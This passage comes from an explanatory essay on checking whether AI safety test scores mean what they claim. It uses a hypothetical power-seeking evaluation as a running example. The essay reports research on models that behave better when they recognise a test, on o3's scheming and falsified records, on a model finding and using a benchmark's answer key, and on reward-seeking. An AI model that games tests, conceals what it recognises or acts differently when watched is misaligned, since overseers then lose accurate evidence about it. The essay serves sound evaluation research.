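| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, as it is by default, the model seemed unaffected until harmful advice made up 90% of its training. A developer who tested only the 75% version this way would have found that the checks agreed. A second training run gave a similar result, and so did a second AI judge that graded answers from 1 to 7. But all these checks kept reasoning on, and switching it off lowered the same model's score by 30 points relative to its control.

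The control is important because even training on correct medical advice made Llama 3.1 8B, Kaplan's second model, refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the unmodified version. If the model trained on harmful advice had been compared with the unmodified one, that drop would have been counted as an effect of the harmful advice. In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that a pooled score over seven properties changed by only −2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

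### Two readings of the flat line

Kaplan concludes that the model had learnt a harmful disposition and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. The weights were the same with reasoning on or off, and with reasoning off the answers changed steadily with the dose, as did the internal reading. Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, also shifted at 75%, by 19 points. On this view the default test missed a real change, which matters because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

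But the default test may have been right about the default setting. With reasoning on, the 75% version gave harmful advice in response to only 2% of new patients' questions, so even the behaviour it had practised in training was nearly absent. Little change in self-interest under the same conditions is consistent with that. The versions also differ in their share of bad medical advice, and nobody knows how much self-interest a given share should produce, so a flat line doesn't by itself prove that the test is insensitive.

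The internal readings don't settle the matter, because Kaplan took them with reasoning off and they can't show what disposition governs the model's answers after it has reasoned. They also respond to other changes. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from the harmful content.

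The line is flat partly because the scores are close to the top of the scale. With reasoning on, the control gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between good models. Odds allow for this better than percentage points do. Training on entirely harmful advice divided the odds of an aligned answer by about 5 with reasoning on and by about 9 with it off, a much smaller contrast than the drops of 12 and 43 percentage points. But when 75% of the advice was harmful, the odds were divided by about 1.4 with reasoning on and 5 with it off, so the ceiling can't explain most of the gap at that level.

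Some of it may also come from discarded attempts. When the model used up its limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) without answering, Kaplan asked again. In a separate run that cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% version was 4.4 points worse than the control, a small but detectable difference.

It isn't clear why reasoning has this effect. Just 256 tokens of it reduced the difference at 75% harmful from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to reduce the difference somewhat, though that result was less certain. The written reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model doesn't appear to have been planning harm in its reasoning and then giving aligned answers. Reasoning may let the original safety training override what the model learnt later. Alternatively, the later training, which contained no written reasoning,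 may have mostly changed how the model answers directly, in which case the reasoned answers weren't concealing a harmful disposition. To test the second explanation, Kaplan suggests training on examples that include reasoning.

The correct reading depends on the property the test is meant to measure. If the developer claims that the model rarely seeks power with reasoning on, the default test measured the right thing. If the claim is about the model under any setting a customer can choose, or about how training changed it, the test missed a large change. "The model rarely seeks power" could mean any of these, so the developer should test with reasoning on and off, and name the setting in the claim.

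### Changing a suspected cause

Some properties, such as reward-seeking, are defined by why a model acts, so no score for a single behaviour can capture them. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training favours whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do what it predicts the grader will reward, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the two coincide.

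Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some behaviour $f$ and another party, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is the gap in how often the copies show the behaviour:

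$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Before comparing tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds to avoid the ceiling problem that affected Kaplan's percentages.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed the tool to finish its work. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learnt that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learnt that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version may have absorbed the documents better, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase in the gap, because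 in experiments on coding style, conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced little change between early and late versions. These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

The first version of the method failed a known-groups test. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership respectively. The documents in this first version described only one party's wishes, and the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party that was. More repetitions would only have confirmed this misleading result. The models' written reasoning showed why the shifts were similar. A model trained to please the leadership read that EU law required a coding style and inferred that the leadership would want to comply.

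Putting two parties in conflict solved most of the problem. The measure then pointed to the right party in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new one had at least moved towards users. This seems reasonable, but it means that the behaviour of this supposedly known group was not well established.

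They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points on one coding habit, against 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points. These cases are closer to what a developer would meet in practice, because nobody had directly trained the models to favour the grader. A developer who suspects that a model leaves passwords alone only because graders penalise their use could adapt this design.

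### Predicting behaviour after release

All of these tests use models that somebody altered, so they leave open whether scores predict what ordinary models do in use. Psychometricians call this the question of predictive validity. To answer it, a developer has to record scores before release, measure the same behaviour afterwards, and do this for enough models or behaviours to see a pattern. The later measurement should not repeat the test's mistakes, so it usually needs a different judge.

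An easier first step is to compare models' scores with their behaviour outside the test at about the same time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as caution and wordiness. The questionnaire's five scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93. The models also answered ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the same habits. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the low average. For caution, the habit that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14.

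The best evidence from actual deployment comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. For each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving users about tools, they used the share of new replies that showed it as a forecast, then measured the rate in real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, they revised the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They analysed three earlier releases in retrospect.

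They compared the simulation's forecasts with a more traditional test, made of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the traditional test in 7. Three of the traditional test's six misses concerned extremist content, for which it found no bad answers from either model and so predicted no change. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but this is direct evidence that a safety test can poorly predict whether a new model will behave worse than the last one.

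Its scores are an even poorer guide to how often a behaviour occurs in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but harassment appeared in 0.063% of its replies in real use. The developer's 4.3% can't be used to forecast power-seeking in deployment either, because the generator wrote every question to invite power-seeking.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was on average no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change from the previous model, though it beat that forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale), but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than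 others, so a forecast can correlate strongly with the outcome without anticipating any change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect they can reduce.

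The forecasts and the real rates also came from the same AI graders, which may have made the same mistakes in both. Comparing the forecasts with human labels for a sample of the real conversations would be a more independent test.

Outside researchers cannot access such conversations, but they can use public ones. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

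### Rare harms

The harms that matter most are often too rare to test this way. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a case, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million. A service with hundreds of millions of conversations would produce dozens of cases.

Even 30 million conversations would be hard to judge. If about three of them were real cases, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would also raise about 3,000 false alarms. Someone would have to read every flagged conversation, and the rate of real cases would still be very uncertain.

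Developers also remove much of the evidence on whether scores predict behaviour. If they release only models that score below 5%, nobody sees how the higher-scoring models would have behaved in use, and the released models' scores may vary too little to show a relation with behaviour. Monitoring and other safeguards prevent some of the harm that a bad score might have predicted, so a low rate of harm after release doesn't prove that the score was misleading.

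Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If half of all cases occurred in a recognisable 1% of conversations, a developer could find those cases about 50 times as efficiently by looking only there. The correction requires knowing how common such conversations are, and searching only those conversations gives no information about cases elsewhere. The method also fails when a new model has abilities or tools that were not needed in the old conversations. If the developer's next model can hire contractors or move money, records of earlier models answering questions will not contain situations in which it could misuse those abilities.

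## Finding out whether models recognise every version as a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they notice one. Suppose the developer's model recognises 90% of the generator's questions as tests. It gives power-seeking answers to 2% of those, and to 25% of the questions it takes for real. Its score is then

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 4.3\%$$

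which is what the developer found. In real use, where few situations look like tests, the rate could be close to 25%. More test sets from the same generator would still give about 4%, because roughly the same share of the questions would look artificial each time.

Test recognition is an artefact that different test sets share, so changing the generator may not remove it, although it would remove a bias peculiar to one writer. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also labelled existing safety evaluations as tests, so even an independently built test may look artificial to a model.

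Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions and $P_D$ the rate in conditions like those of real use. They prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal the gap. For example, a model that shows a behaviour in every test and never in use has the same average, 50%, as one that shows it half the time everywhere. The developer is worse off than that, because all 900 questions are test-like and say nothing about $P_D$. With a score of 4.3% and a release limit of 5%, the model would exceed the limit in use if its real rate were just 0.7 points higher than its rate in the test.

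### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Sometimes all three happen together. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on the web research benchmark BrowseComp, noticed that the questions looked like they came from a benchmark, identified it, found the answer key and used it.

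A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. As Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, nobody measured whether the models behaved differently in those cases, so the figures don't show that either score was wrong.

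Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured separately whether six open-weight models recognised tests internally and whether they said so in their answers. In every model, a classifier that read the internal activity could separate real chat messages from items in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But an AI judge found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The two measures also barely agreed on which prompts looked like tests. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than when a random direction replaced the classifier's.

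The correlation is weak partly because no measure can correlate strongly with a score that is nearly always zero. The real messages and the test items also differed in subject and style, which may have helped the classifier. Still, someone who counts mentions of testing can't assume that the count reflects what the model has internally recognised.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 ran the scenarios through a modified version of Petri, playing the users and simulating the tools. The researchers had copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,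 because the original Petri sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. They found no confirmed sabotage, and then had to judge how strong that evidence was.

They first counted unprompted mentions of a possible test, using an AI model to search the transcripts and people to review what it flagged. The new Opus mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning. A mention is also limited evidence that a model believed it was being tested, since the models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

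The model running the scenario could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did so after the target model voiced suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss many of these statements, so Souly and colleagues also reported the average over all versions.

**Prompted classification** instead measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked. In one method, the target model received two transcripts in random order and had to choose the one more likely to come from a test. In the other, it received a single transcript, presented as its own previous conversation, and had to classify it as a test or not.

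Both methods need **real transcripts** for comparison, and the researchers used logs of their own institute's work with Claude Code. An AI model summarised the tasks in those logs, and the modified Petri simulated the same tasks again. The real and simulated transcripts then involved the same kinds of work, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. Even the best model, the new Opus, picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the others did slightly worse than guessing. (A score far below 50% would not be reassuring, because it would mean that the model could tell the two apart but had the labels the wrong way round.)

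On the sabotage scenarios, all the models tested this way could distinguish the simulations from real use. Their responses often mentioned that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The researchers had largely fixed the environment, but the task itself still made the scenarios look like tests. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each simulated one came from the model judging it.

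The institute later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the results in that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of a pair | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single test conversation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The ability to recognise tests had increased, but anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The last row is hard to interpret alone, because a model that labels 45% of real conversations as tests would get the same result even if it couldn't tell the two apart. The mention rates for Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are also well below those in the case study, so it is safer to compare models within each round of testing than across the two.

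### Evidence that recognition improves scores

The best-known evidence comes from work on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. A model schemes when it covertly acts against what its developers or users want. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, recall that the released o3 model sometimes reasoned that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. In the experiments, suppressing reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it.

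Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the results can't establish a lasting reduction in scheming outside the test. The results also don't show that the reduction disappears in real use, because a test scenario in which the model doesn't reason about being tested still differs from real use in many other ways.

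A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much the effect can vary between similar models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work. Only that line changed, though, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop.

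Bharadwaj summarises similar evidence from the AI company Goodfire and the UK institute, who found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Researchers have also altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their recognition of tests, as in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. This changed behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests.

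In January 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but Apollo and Anthropic agreed that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

This was a reasonable decision given what Apollo had found. Misbehaviour in a test the model recognises still shows that it can misbehave, but good behaviour in such a test is much weaker evidence. The UK institute saw mentions in only 2.3% of its conversations with an early version of the same model, so the mention rate seems to depend heavily on the test and shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of the model.

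Anthropic examined Opus 4.6's internals and estimated from them that, if the model did not recognise tests, it would behave only slightly worse than it had in the audit and still much better than Opus 4.1.

No such estimate seems to exist for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Its system card, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The shares for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema objects, these shares don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

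### Evidence of little effect, or the opposite one

Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice is somewhat reassuring, because answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others.

One example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya directly concerns power-seeking. A model fills in a private survey that will determine what powers it receives, and then has to give a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers. The test is whether it falsifies the copy. During one stage of o3's training, the model reasoned more and more about possible oversight in this scenario, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Across a wider set of alignment tests, explicit recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. Misbehaviour stayed about as high or increased in many of the tests where the model reasoned a lot about oversight.

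Recognising a test may even make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluation than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when it was given the correct objective and in the other when it was given a wrong one. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

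A model may use the password because it wrongly thinks the question tests whether it can finish the job. The developer's 4.3% would then be too high. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. It therefore makes sense to record what a model thinks the test is for, as well as whether it mentions a test.

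A change in behaviour may also be unrelated to safety. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording made a small open-weight model write longer reasoning on mathematics problems but did not consistently improve its accuracy.

These findings can be reconciled, because o3 may have been recognising the tests before it began to mention them. Its stated recognition rose during training, but Heidari and colleagues found that stated recognition was a poor guide to internal recognition in other models. In experiments that label a task as a test, the label adds no information if the model has already recognised the test. A null result could therefore mean that recognition has no effect or that the model recognised the test without the label. Hsu and Arnesen's models may have recognised the tests without labels, and the older Fable model may also have done so.

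The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the newer model may have responded to that hint as well as to the word "benchmark". There is good evidence that recognition changes behaviour in some models and some tests, but it doesn't support a standard correction, such as doubling every score, because the effect varies in both size and direction.

### Estimating the gap for one's own test

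The developer can first score realism by pairing test conversations with real ones and asking people, other models and the target model which is the test. The real conversations should involve similar work, such as cases where an assistant came across a password. A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If the target model identifies the test in 62 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 52% to 71%.

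It is useful to ask the target model whether each version is a test, because it may detect cues that people miss. But its answers show whether it can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility during the task. A model could also deliberately answer wrongly to hide this ability.

The developer can then **compare the more and less test-like questions** without writing new ones. Suppose the 450 most test-like questions drew 9 power-seeking answers (2.0%) and the other 450 drew 30 (6.7%). The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 7.3.

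If a model misbehaved less often on the more artificial-looking half of the questions, that would be a warning sign, but recognising the test may not be the cause. Those questions may also describe more outrageous actions, which the model would avoid anyway. Comparing the transcripts that mention a test with those that don't has the same problem. And if even the most realistic questions are obvious tests, the model may misbehave at the same rate on both halves but at quite a different rate in real use.

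The developer can deal with the first of these problems by varying realism while holding the task fixed. This means writing each scenario twice, with the same password, permissions and consequences. One version keeps the generator's tidy setting, while the other has cluttered folders, irrelevant error messages and a user who writes the way real users do.

Suppose the model gives power-seeking answers to 12 of 300 scenarios in the tidy version and 27 in the realistic one, including 7 scenarios where it does so in both. It then gives such answers to 5 scenarios only in the tidy version and 20 only in the realistic one. The rate is 5 percentage points higher in the realistic version, and the formula for paired scenarios used earlier for answer formats gives an interval from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The developer can then change the folders, the error messages and the user's style one at a time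 to find out which detail matters.

The judge also needs checking. Vishwarupe and colleagues require it to score the same answer the same way in both settings, because a judge that is stricter about realistic transcripts would create a gap by itself. They also recommend trying several versions of "real use", since customers use a model in different ways.

Comparing behaviour has the important advantage of not depending on what the model says. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in use. They replaced parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, and it still added type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a second model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The researchers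 trained the models to behave this way, so the results don't measure how common unstated recognition is, but they show that a model may recognise a test even if its transcript never mentions one.

Training can also remove a model's mentions of oversight and grading without anyone knowing what else it has removed. One test measured whether o3 would falsify records. Between a late stage of training and the model's release, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learnt to behave well for the right reasons, or may only have learnt to stop mentioning oversight and grading.

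The paired comparison can miss recognition if the model recognises both versions as tests, so the developer should repeat the realism check on each. If the model identifies the tidy version as a test 90% of the time and the realistic one 88% of the time, the developer can conclude very little from finding no difference in power-seeking. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught could pass every version, a limitation that Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests.

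Adding detail to the setting may not help much if models recognise the test from the task itself. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A developer with suitable records can avoid much of this problem by replaying real conversations, and Williams and colleagues designed their simulation of deployment partly for that purpose. Replay might work for questions about passwords, since assistants do receive them in real use.

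Finding a comparable task from real use is much harder for the questions about resisting shutdown, because few real conversations contain anything similar. When no defensible real-use version of a task exists, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use as undetermined. Souly and colleagues are a little more optimistic. If a real shutdown would look just as much like a test, the model may suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the evaluation could still be a fair guide to what it would do in a real shutdown.

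## Deciding what the evidence allows one to claim

After running some of these checks, the developer has mixed results and must still decide what to claim about the model. Kane advised writing out the inferences that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then testing the weakest. His later work names four: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain them for people who assess doctors and nurses. For a test of power-seeking, the four inferences look like this.

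| Step | Checks that support it | Claim that remains if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | Human labels for flagged and passed answers; reading raw answers beside their scores | The judge flags about 4% of the answers |
| From the score to all comparable questions | Regenerated sets, grouping of near-copies, a second generator, human-written questions | The model gives power-seeking answers to about 4% of this generator's questions |
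| From the questions to power-seeking | Other formats and wordings, other measures, models of known behaviour, test recognition | The model gives few power-seeking answers to questions of this kind |
| From power-seeking to a decision | Replayed conversations, severity of the harm, a limit set in advance | The model rarely seeks power in the situations tested |

When a check shows that a test doesn't measure the intended property, the test can usually still support a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues make this a main point of their framework because people often discard such tests.

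Extra evidence at one step can't make up for a gap at another. Cook and Hatala apply this to reliability, saying that plenty of evidence that scores are consistent doesn't remove the need for evidence about content, relations with other measures, or consequences. Regenerating the test a hundred times would therefore still leave the developer on the second row of the table.

An argument can fail even when each of its steps is well supported. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that companies and researchers often produce the evidence for each step separately, about slightly different things. One study might test a bare model, and another a product in which a person reviews the model's work. Both may be sound, but the first result isn't a premise for the second. For example, sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because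 of how they were built, but a later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. For the developer, the likely mismatch is that the test was run with reasoning on, while customers switch it off.

Reynolds suggests marking each step as supported, defeated or unresolved. The "unresolved" category is useful because a check nobody has run is easy to mistake for one the test has passed.

### The verdict on 4%, 5% and 4%

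Suppose the developer now gives a second generator only the definition of power-seeking and has it write 300 questions. People who have not seen any of the earlier questions write another 300. The format and the judge stay the same. The new model gives power-seeking answers to 54 of the second generator's questions (18%) and 63 of the human-written ones (21%). The developer also tests the model's predecessor and three competitors.

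| Model | First generator | Second generator | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | 1% | 7% | 9% |
| New model | 4% | 18% | 21% |
| Predecessor | 7% | 27% | 30% |
| Competitor 2 | 10% | 36% | 38% |
| Competitor 3 | 14% | 46% | 49% |

The jump from 4% is too large to be due to chance. The new model's 95% Wilson intervals are 3.2% to 5.9% on the first generator's questions, 14% to 23% on the second's, and 17% to 26% on the human-written ones.

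The judge's errors probably don't explain the gap either. When compared with human labels earlier, the judge had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.3%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the first result to 3.1% but raises the other two to about 20% and 23%, because false negatives outnumber false positives once real cases are common. The judge would have to be far less accurate on the new questions to produce the gap by itself. The developer can check this by having people label a sample of those answers too.

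Three claims are at stake:

- **"On this generator's questions, the model gives power-seeking answers to about 4%."** This stands. The three original test sets are good evidence for it, as long as the developer names the generator, the format and the judge.
- **"The new model seeks power less than its predecessor."** This may stand. The order of all five models is the same in every column, and for each pair of neighbours the gap is larger than chance would easily produce. But every column comes from the same judge and the same format, and a general reluctance to act could produce the same order.
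- **"The model rarely seeks power."** This falls. The low rate appeared only with one generator.

The developer can withdraw the third claim without knowing which questions are best. The claim could still be defended if the second generator and the human writers had both counted ordinary requests for permission as power-seeking, but the developer would have to read the questions to show this. The results don't establish that the model seeks power a fifth of the time either, because the human-written questions have their own biases. The developer also shouldn't average the three columns to get 14%, because that figure depends on how many sets of each kind are included.

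The size of the improvement is also less certain than its direction. The new model beats its predecessor by 3 percentage points in the first column and by 9 in the others. The relative improvement varies less, because the new model gives 30% to 40% fewer power-seeking answers in all three columns.

Something similar happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to measure progress in image recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how another team rebuilt its test set by copying the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Several other image collections showed the same pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but only weakly support claims about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

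The ImageNet results don't show that rankings can be trusted in general. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found that existing tests of bias often ranked models quite differently. The table above makes the developer's ranking credible, but the ranking would need to be checked again for another property.

### Results that would support the stronger claim

Now suppose the new questions had agreed with the old ones, with 3% from the second generator and 4% from the human writers. That alone would establish the second step. For the third, suppose also that:

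- the rate is 4% when the questions don't list any options;
- a copy trained to seek power scores 60%, while a copy trained to be sycophantic stays at 4%;
- the rate is 5% in realistic versions of the scenarios, which the model can't tell from real use much better than by guessing.

Each of these results rules out a particular alternative explanation. The developer could then reasonably write that the model rarely seeks power in scenarios about access, budgets and shutdown.

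These better results still don't meet the rule that a model must score below 5%. With 15 power-seeking answers to 300 realistic scenarios, the interval runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. A model that gives such answers 4% of the time must be tested on roughly 1,900 unrelated questions before the upper end of its interval drops below 5%. If the rate is 2%, a little over 200 are enough. "Rarely" is a looser claim than "below 5%", so a developer can have good evidence for the first but not the second.

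### What each use of the score needs

The PSA blood test for prostate cancer shows how much a test's use matters. Cook and Hatala describe it as highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

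A developer who wants to **watch one model for change** is like the doctor following a patient. A large bias does little harm if it stays the same. The dangerous errors are noise and drift. Drift can occur when the judge's supplier updates it, or when a later version of the model has trained on similar questions or recognises more of them as tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the exact version and settings of the model, the judge, the prompts and the scoring rules, which prevents some of these errors. The developer should first run Kaplan's null test, which measures how much the score moves when nothing has changed, and then confirm that the score rises when power-seeking does. A test made of obvious traps might stay at 4% while the model became more power-seeking.

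**Ranking models** requires the bias to affect them all equally. The errors to look for are interactions between the test and particular models, such as a generator whose questions suit one model or a judge that is lenient towards it. The developer's ranking held when the generator changed, so the next check should be to score all five models with a second judge. In Fogliato and colleagues' audit, changing the judge reversed the order of two models.

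**Certifying that a rate is below a limit** is the most demanding use, because a bias shared by every model doesn't cancel out as it does when comparing models. The developer has to check the question writers, the judge's error rates, the format and whether models recognize the test, and then show that the test situations resemble those the limit covers.

The decision also depends on how often such situations arise. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment for tests of refusal:

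$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of such requests in real use}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Such requests were also over a hundred times as common in a public collection of chatbot conversations. By the formula, the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm once in about 90,000 queries, and one for sexual content once in about 110. The published table gives a lower frequency for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. Both estimates from the formula are rough, because they assume that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the test.

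Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. They would treat the failure rate in a benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. That is cautious but not always true, because OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts drew unsafe answers far more often than real conversations did. The margin also has to cover an error of unknown size. For example, doubling the developer's 4.3% gives 8.6%, less than half the rate from the human-written questions.

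A test is often good enough for only one of these uses. For example, one checklist scores surgical staff on setting up an operating robot. According to *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, the evidence supports using it for feedback in training but not yet for accreditation. Kane notes that rejecting one use of a score doesn't necessarily invalidate the interpretation behind it. A sound interpretation is also not enough by itself to justify a use.

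### Spending a small budget

Testers with little money are tempted to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. Kane warned that in the worst case, they pick one easy kind and treat it as a complete answer. He compared research without a plan to an old joke about a pilot who tells passengers they are making excellent time thanks to a tailwind, even though the radio and compass are broken and the plane is lost.

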